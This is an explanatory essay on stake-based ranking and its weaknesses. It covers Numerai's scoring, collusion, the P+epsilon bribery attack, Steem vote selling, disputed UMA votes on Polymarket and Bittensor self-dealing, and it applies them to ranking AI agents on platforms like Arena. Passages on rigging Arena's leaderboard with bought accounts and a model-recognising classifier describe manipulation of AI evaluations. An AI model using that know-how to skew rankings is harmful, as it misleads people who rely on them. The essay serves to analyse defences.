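Numerai, a hedge fund, settles stakes using stock market results, which its participants don't control. Data scientists submit predictions about the market and stake a token called NMR on them. Numerai combines the predictions for its own trading. Once the results are in, it pays tokens for accurate predictions and destroys part of the stake behind poor ones.

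In 2026 Numerai began to move to a system in which each round has a separate stake. For its main tournament, the multipliers in Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* give

gain or loss = stake × (3 × CORR + 15 × MMC).

CORR is the correlation between the predictions and the later results. MMC measures what the predictions add to Numerai's combined forecast. With a CORR of 0.02 and an MMC of 0.005, a stake of 10 NMR earns 10 × (0.06 + 0.075) = 1.35 NMR. With a CORR of −0.02 and an MMC of −0.005, the participant loses 1.35 NMR.

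The second term discourages copying. A copy of the combined forecast would add nothing to it, so MMC would be zero and the gain would fall from 1.35 to 0.60. On Bittensor, by contrast, a perfect copy of the consensus earns the most.

A participant can now lose the entire stake in a round, compared with at most 5% before, but each stake is smaller because the participant's tokens are split across 24 overlapping rounds. Under the old rules, someone with 240 NMR had all of it at stake in every round and could lose up to 12 NMR per round. The new system locks only 10 NMR in each round, so the most they can lose per round is 10 NMR.

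These rules satisfy the premises that wrong judgements lose money and that something other than the stakes decides who loses. But people with better models may not stake more, and the stakes may not improve the combined forecast. Numerai could test whether the stakes help by comparing its forecast with one that gives every participant equal weight. Participants also have to trust Numerai to calculate the scores correctly, because the blockchain records only the results that Numerai submits.

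A website for a bicycle repair shop has no market price, so someone would have to produce another measurable result to settle the stakes. An organiser could have 20 shops use each agent's site for a month and count double bookings, lost bookings and complaints. But the organiser could then rank the agents directly from those figures. Stakes would still be useful for ranking the agents a month earlier, or for choosing which five of thirty agents to include in the trial.

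## Collusion and vote buying

Collusion is coordination between separate parties who share the gain from moving a ranking. In *Coordination, good and bad* (2020), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes it as coordination within part of a group at the expense of the rest. When votes or stakes decide the result, people can profit by fixing it beforehand. Numerai's participants, by contrast, gain nothing by agreeing on a false forecast, because their earnings depend on the stock market.

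Colluders are separate people who change their votes because of an arrangement between them. Identity checks don't stop them, and their votes can look independent. Someone who votes from forty accounts isn't colluding, because they have no partners, and the platform only has to work out that one person controls all the accounts. Campaigners who ask people to try an agent aren't colluding either, because those people still vote for the output they prefer. Copiers, such as the Bittensor validators who resubmit the published consensus, follow others without any agreement.

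Some cases are hard to classify as campaigning or collusion. A company that asks its 500 employees to use Arena is campaigning if they vote for the answers they like best. If it also teaches them to recognise its own model and they vote for that model whatever it writes, they are colluding, since they benefit through their jobs and shares. The simulated attack that moved a model from second place to first took 45,000 requests, which would be 90 per employee at this company.

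A developer's fans may organise without the developer's knowledge. If they only encourage each other to vote, they change who votes but not how anyone judges the agents. If they agree to back the developer's agent however well it performs, they are colluding even though nobody pays them, because they get the result they want and mislead everyone who relies on the ranking.

Two validators that give top scores to each other's agents are colluding, even though neither scores its own. A validator that scores an agent it secretly owns is self-dealing rather than colluding, because it acts alone.

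### Why votes are cheap to buy

People sell their votes for little because each voter gets only a small part of the benefit of a correct result but keeps the whole bribe, according to an essay republished by Blockcast. Suppose 1,001 voters would each lose $50 if the worse agent won, and a single vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result. An honest vote is then worth 50 cents to the voter, so a briber who offers $1 per vote can buy a majority for $501 and cause about $50,000 of harm.

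If the platform rewards voters for siding with the majority, a briber may not have to pay anything. Buterin (2015) explains how this works in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

Suppose that 101 people vote on whether an agent's booking site is faulty, and everyone in the majority earns 1 token. The site does double-book. The agent's developer promises 1.10 tokens to anyone who votes "sound", payable only if "faulty" wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

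| | Vote "faulty" | Vote "sound", no bribe | Vote "sound", with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "faulty" | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Most others vote "sound" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the bribe, voters do best by siding with the majority. With it, voting "sound" pays more in both rows, so even a voter who is certain that the bribe will fail earns more by taking it. If everyone reasons this way, "sound" wins, the condition for paying the bribe is never met, and the developer pays nothing. In general, if the normal reward is P, the promised payment has to be slightly larger, P + ε.

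The argument assumes that voters believe the promise. The developer can make it credible by locking 55 tokens in a program on a blockchain, which is enough because at most 50 of the 101 voters can be on the losing side. The argument also assumes that the developer can see who voted for what, since otherwise everyone could claim the bribe, and that voters care only about the payment. If 60 of them vote honestly regardless of the bribe, "faulty" wins and the developer owes the other 41 about 45 tokens.

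The developer must also be the only briber. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that plain majority voting may be somewhat resistant to this attack. For example, if a competitor promises 1.10 tokens to those who vote "faulty" and lose, every voter earns most by voting with the minority. The vote should then split almost evenly, and one of the two bribers has to pay nearly half of the voters.

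Buterin's preferred remedy is a large deposit that voters lose if they back the losing side in a close vote. With 100 tokens at risk, the bribe would have to exceed 101 tokens per voter, and the developer would have to lock up more than 5,000. The attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but few people could make the promise credible. Buterin also concedes that such voting may work in practice because enough people are honest, and Bitcoin has survived despite a similar theoretical weakness.

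Arena is less exposed to this kind of bribery because it doesn't pay voters for agreeing with each other. An Arena voter who expected the bribed side to win would earn nothing by joining it, so even a slight preference for honesty would undo the scheme. Token-curated registries and Bittensor do reward agreement, and Bittensor's scores are public.

### Paid votes on Steem

Steem, a blockchain that paid people to write and rank posts on the social network Steemit, had an open market for votes. In August 2018, it distributed about 53,800 of its tokens a day, worth roughly $135,000 at the median exchange rate for January to August of that year. Votes determined each post's share of this money, and each vote counted in proportion to the tokens the voter had locked up. Authors received 75% of a post's reward, and the people who voted for it shared the rest.

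Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, examined the records of 1.12 million users from March 2016 to August 2018. They looked for cases where a user sent a payment with only a link to their own recent post, and the recipient then voted for that post within a week of its publication. They found 2,939,051 such trades, 16% of all transfers. The busiest seller made 113,068 of them and earned nearly $1 million, a little under $9 per trade. Many of the suspected sellers were automated accounts with words like "boost" or "upvote" in their names.

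Large token holders, who had the most influence over the ranking, rented their voting weight to these bots for regular payments. Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* also found evidence of vote buying in Steemit's transactions.

The 16% is a share of payments, not of votes. Steemit's users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so suspicious votes were a small minority. But the bots voted with borrowed weight, so their votes probably had a disproportionate effect on the ranking.

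Authors could also vote for themselves. A self-vote earned them the author's 75% plus a voter's share of the remainder, while a vote for a better post by someone else earned only the voter's share. Users could cast about ten full-strength votes a day, so each self-vote left one fewer for other people's work. *A Puff of Steem* (2018) simulated 100 honest users and up to 100 selfish ones, and concluded that the profit from self-voting may harm ranking quality.

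Even when no one bought votes, the rewards encouraged people to vote without reading. Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after posts appeared and again just after 30 minutes, when a penalty for early votes ended.

### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

Polymarket leaves disputed bets to UMA, a separate network with its own token. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. After two challenges, UMA's token holders vote, with one vote per token, and the losing side forfeits part of its stake to the winners. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

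In March 2025, a vote by token holders settled a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Traders had traded about $7 million on the contract. The vote resolved it as Yes, although there was no qualifying agreement. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reports that a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth voted Yes with about 1.3 million tokens. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a "market failure".

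The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* reports that the actor held roughly 25% of the voting power and allegedly forced the result. UMA's supporters denied there was an attack. A simple bribe or takeover is also doubtful because the tokens would have cost over $2 million, the wallet had begun collecting them more than a year earlier, and the contract's biggest winner made only about $55,000. However, the owner could keep the tokens and use them in later votes.

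A holder with 25% also needed other voters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, reports that 65% is enough to pass a vote. The others may have had an agreement with this holder, sincerely believed that Yes was right, or feared losing tokens by opposing a large holder. *SoK* uses this case to illustrate that last danger. The vote is therefore good evidence that concentrated voting power can produce a false result, but weak evidence of collusion.

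Nine holders still controlled half of UMA's voting power in June 2026, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). A group of nine can reach a secret agreement much more easily than a group of thousands, and each member has less reason to fear that another will reveal it. BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* adds that planned reforms to UMA's governance had stalled.

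### Voters with bets on the outcome

Many of UMA's voters also trade on Polymarket. Devor checked a random sample of 50 disputed contracts for *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026). In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the outcome, and all of these voters voted for the outcome they had bet on.

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found such a voter in only about one dispute in five. Chance can't explain the difference between this figure and Devor's 72%, which has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The two analyses probably covered different disputes or matched voters to bets differently.

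The perfect match between votes and bets doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is Yes would both bet on Yes and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that these votes had not changed any outcome. A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts they had bet on, and argued that people without bets know too little to judge. Votes on AI agents involve the same trade-off between knowledge and impartiality, since the people who know an agent best often work for its developer or hold its token.

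### Self-dealing on Bittensor

Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, announced in May 2026 that the network would block rewards to subnets that were misusing them. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, one target was "self-mining", in which a subnet with no code uses its stake to direct new tokens to itself. The announcement is good evidence that the problem existed, because Steeves had little reason to invent it, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

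The data on wallets are weaker evidence of collusion because they show only that it was possible. Lui and Sun found that the top 1% of wallets collected 24% of all rewards in the median subnet, and warned that a handful of large holders could collude.

According to Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, validators were already coordinating to punish bad subnets by giving all of their weight to the subnet owner's account, which destroys the rewards that miners would otherwise have received. This protects the network if the validators are right about the subnet, but they can also use it to withhold all rewards from an honest competitor.

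### Secret ballots

Defences against dishonest voting address different problems:

| Defence | One person with many accounts | Bribed voters | A few large token holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | no effect | strong, if voters can't prove their votes | no effect |
| Randomly drawn judges | weak without identity checks | fairly strong | strong, if each person counts once |
| Quadratic voting | makes the problem worse | no effect | strong, if holders can't split their tokens |
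| Proof of personhood | strong | raises the price | no effect while votes depend on tokens |
| Penalties with appeal | strong, where a reviewer can check the answer | the same | the same |

A briber needs to know that voters did what they promised, so a secret ballot has to stop voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), UMA uses commit-reveal, like Bittensor, so its votes are secret only until the reveal, when a briber can check them.

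Voters can also announce their choices early. In March 2026, a UMA voter with about 10% of the vote announced support for Yes in a dispute over whether Donald Trump had spoken to Xi Jinping. The odds of Yes then rose to 96.5%, and Devor found no other news that could explain the rise. Dozens of voters switched after Polymarket published a clarification, and No won.

Truly secret voting is difficult on a blockchain. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that vote buying is possible wherever users create their own keys (the secret codes that authorise their votes), because they can sell control of them. A system called MACI lets voters secretly replace their keys, so a briber can't tell whether a vote still counts. Cryptonews' *Vitalik Backs Anonymous Voting for Ethereum* (2026) reports that Buterin included MACI in a proposal for anonymous voting.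 Voters still have to trust the operator who decrypts the votes not to reveal them.

Arena's voters could prove to a buyer how they voted with a screen recording, because Arena shows the models' names immediately after each vote. Arena could easily weaken this proof by letting users secretly cancel a vote later. Secrecy would have a bigger drawback on public networks, because outsiders could no longer find suspicious votes in public records, as Devor, and Li and Palanisamy, did.

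### Random judges and quadratic voting

If judges can choose which agents to assess, a small group can concentrate on one. Random assignment spreads the group out. If a briber controls 10% of a large pool of judges, the chance that bribed judges form a majority on a random panel of five is 0.9%. If the briber controls 30%, the chance rises to 16%. The platform must also keep the panel's members secret until they have voted, or the briber can approach them after the draw.

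This would suit disputes over a particular agent. At the earlier estimate of $1.07 per careful vote, a panel of five costs a little over $5. Ordinary users' votes are harder to assign, because the repair shop's owner wants to compare sites for her own business and has no reason to judge sites for a stranger's. Arena already chooses the models for each battle at random.

Quadratic voting is meant to limit rich voters' influence by making each additional vote more expensive. In its simplest form, *n* votes cost *n*² tokens. One person with 400 tokens can then buy 20 votes, while forty people with ten tokens each can buy about 126 between them. Under ordinary stake-weighting, the two sides would have equal voting power.

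Splitting an account defeats the rule:

| Accounts | Money in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | $25 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | $1 | 1 | 100 |

Under quadratic voting, a voter who splits their budget evenly across four accounts doubles their influence without spending more, though opening the accounts takes some effort. Separate people can do much the same by trading votes. *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* describes two friends with $100 each, one of whom cares only about cause A and the other only about cause B. If each friend spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If they both split their money equally between the causes, each cause gets about 14. Quadratic voting therefore needs identity checks to guard against duplicate accounts, but two developers could still trade support for their agents.

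### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood means giving each person exactly one account, for example by checking identity documents or scanning eyes. It would stop the splitting shown in the table above, but real people can still sell their votes or rent out their accounts.

The earlier example of a bet on Arena's ranking shows how much requiring a different person for each account might help. The attacker expected to make $27,000 before costs, and needed 900 accounts at $2 each plus a $440 classifier. If the attacker instead had to borrow each account from a different person for $20, the attack would cost $18,440 and still make a profit of about $8,600. At $30 each, it would lose money. The attacker would also have to recruit 900 people without any of them telling Arena, which may be the greater obstacle.

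Arena would lose voters if it required identity checks, because many people would refuse to scan their eyes or upload a passport to compare two chatbots. Such checks make more sense for a small group of paid judges, whose identities the platform may need anyway to pay them.

### Penalties with an appeal

UMA penalises voters on the losing side even if they were right. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters behind the false result lose their stakes, which go towards compensating the people harmed. Before each vote, the system also checks that the stake needed to control it is at least as large as the possible gain from cheating.

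Checking evidence takes work, so voters also need a reward. In a simulation using past data from Polymarket and UMA, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the contracts the system accepted, assuming a moderate cost of checking. Assuming a high cost, the figure stayed below $500. These results exclude contracts the system would have rejected because voters had not staked enough to protect them.

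An appeal would have helped the challenger in the earlier token-curated registry example, who lost 100 tokens despite being right about the double bookings. A reviewer could have confirmed the fault by booking one slot twice, and overturned the vote within minutes. At $120 per dispute, appeals would be far too expensive for everyday comparisons, but they could be worth paying for when a decision determines whether an agent stays on a list that many buyers use. They wouldn't work for disputes over which calendar looks better, because the reviewer could only offer another opinion.
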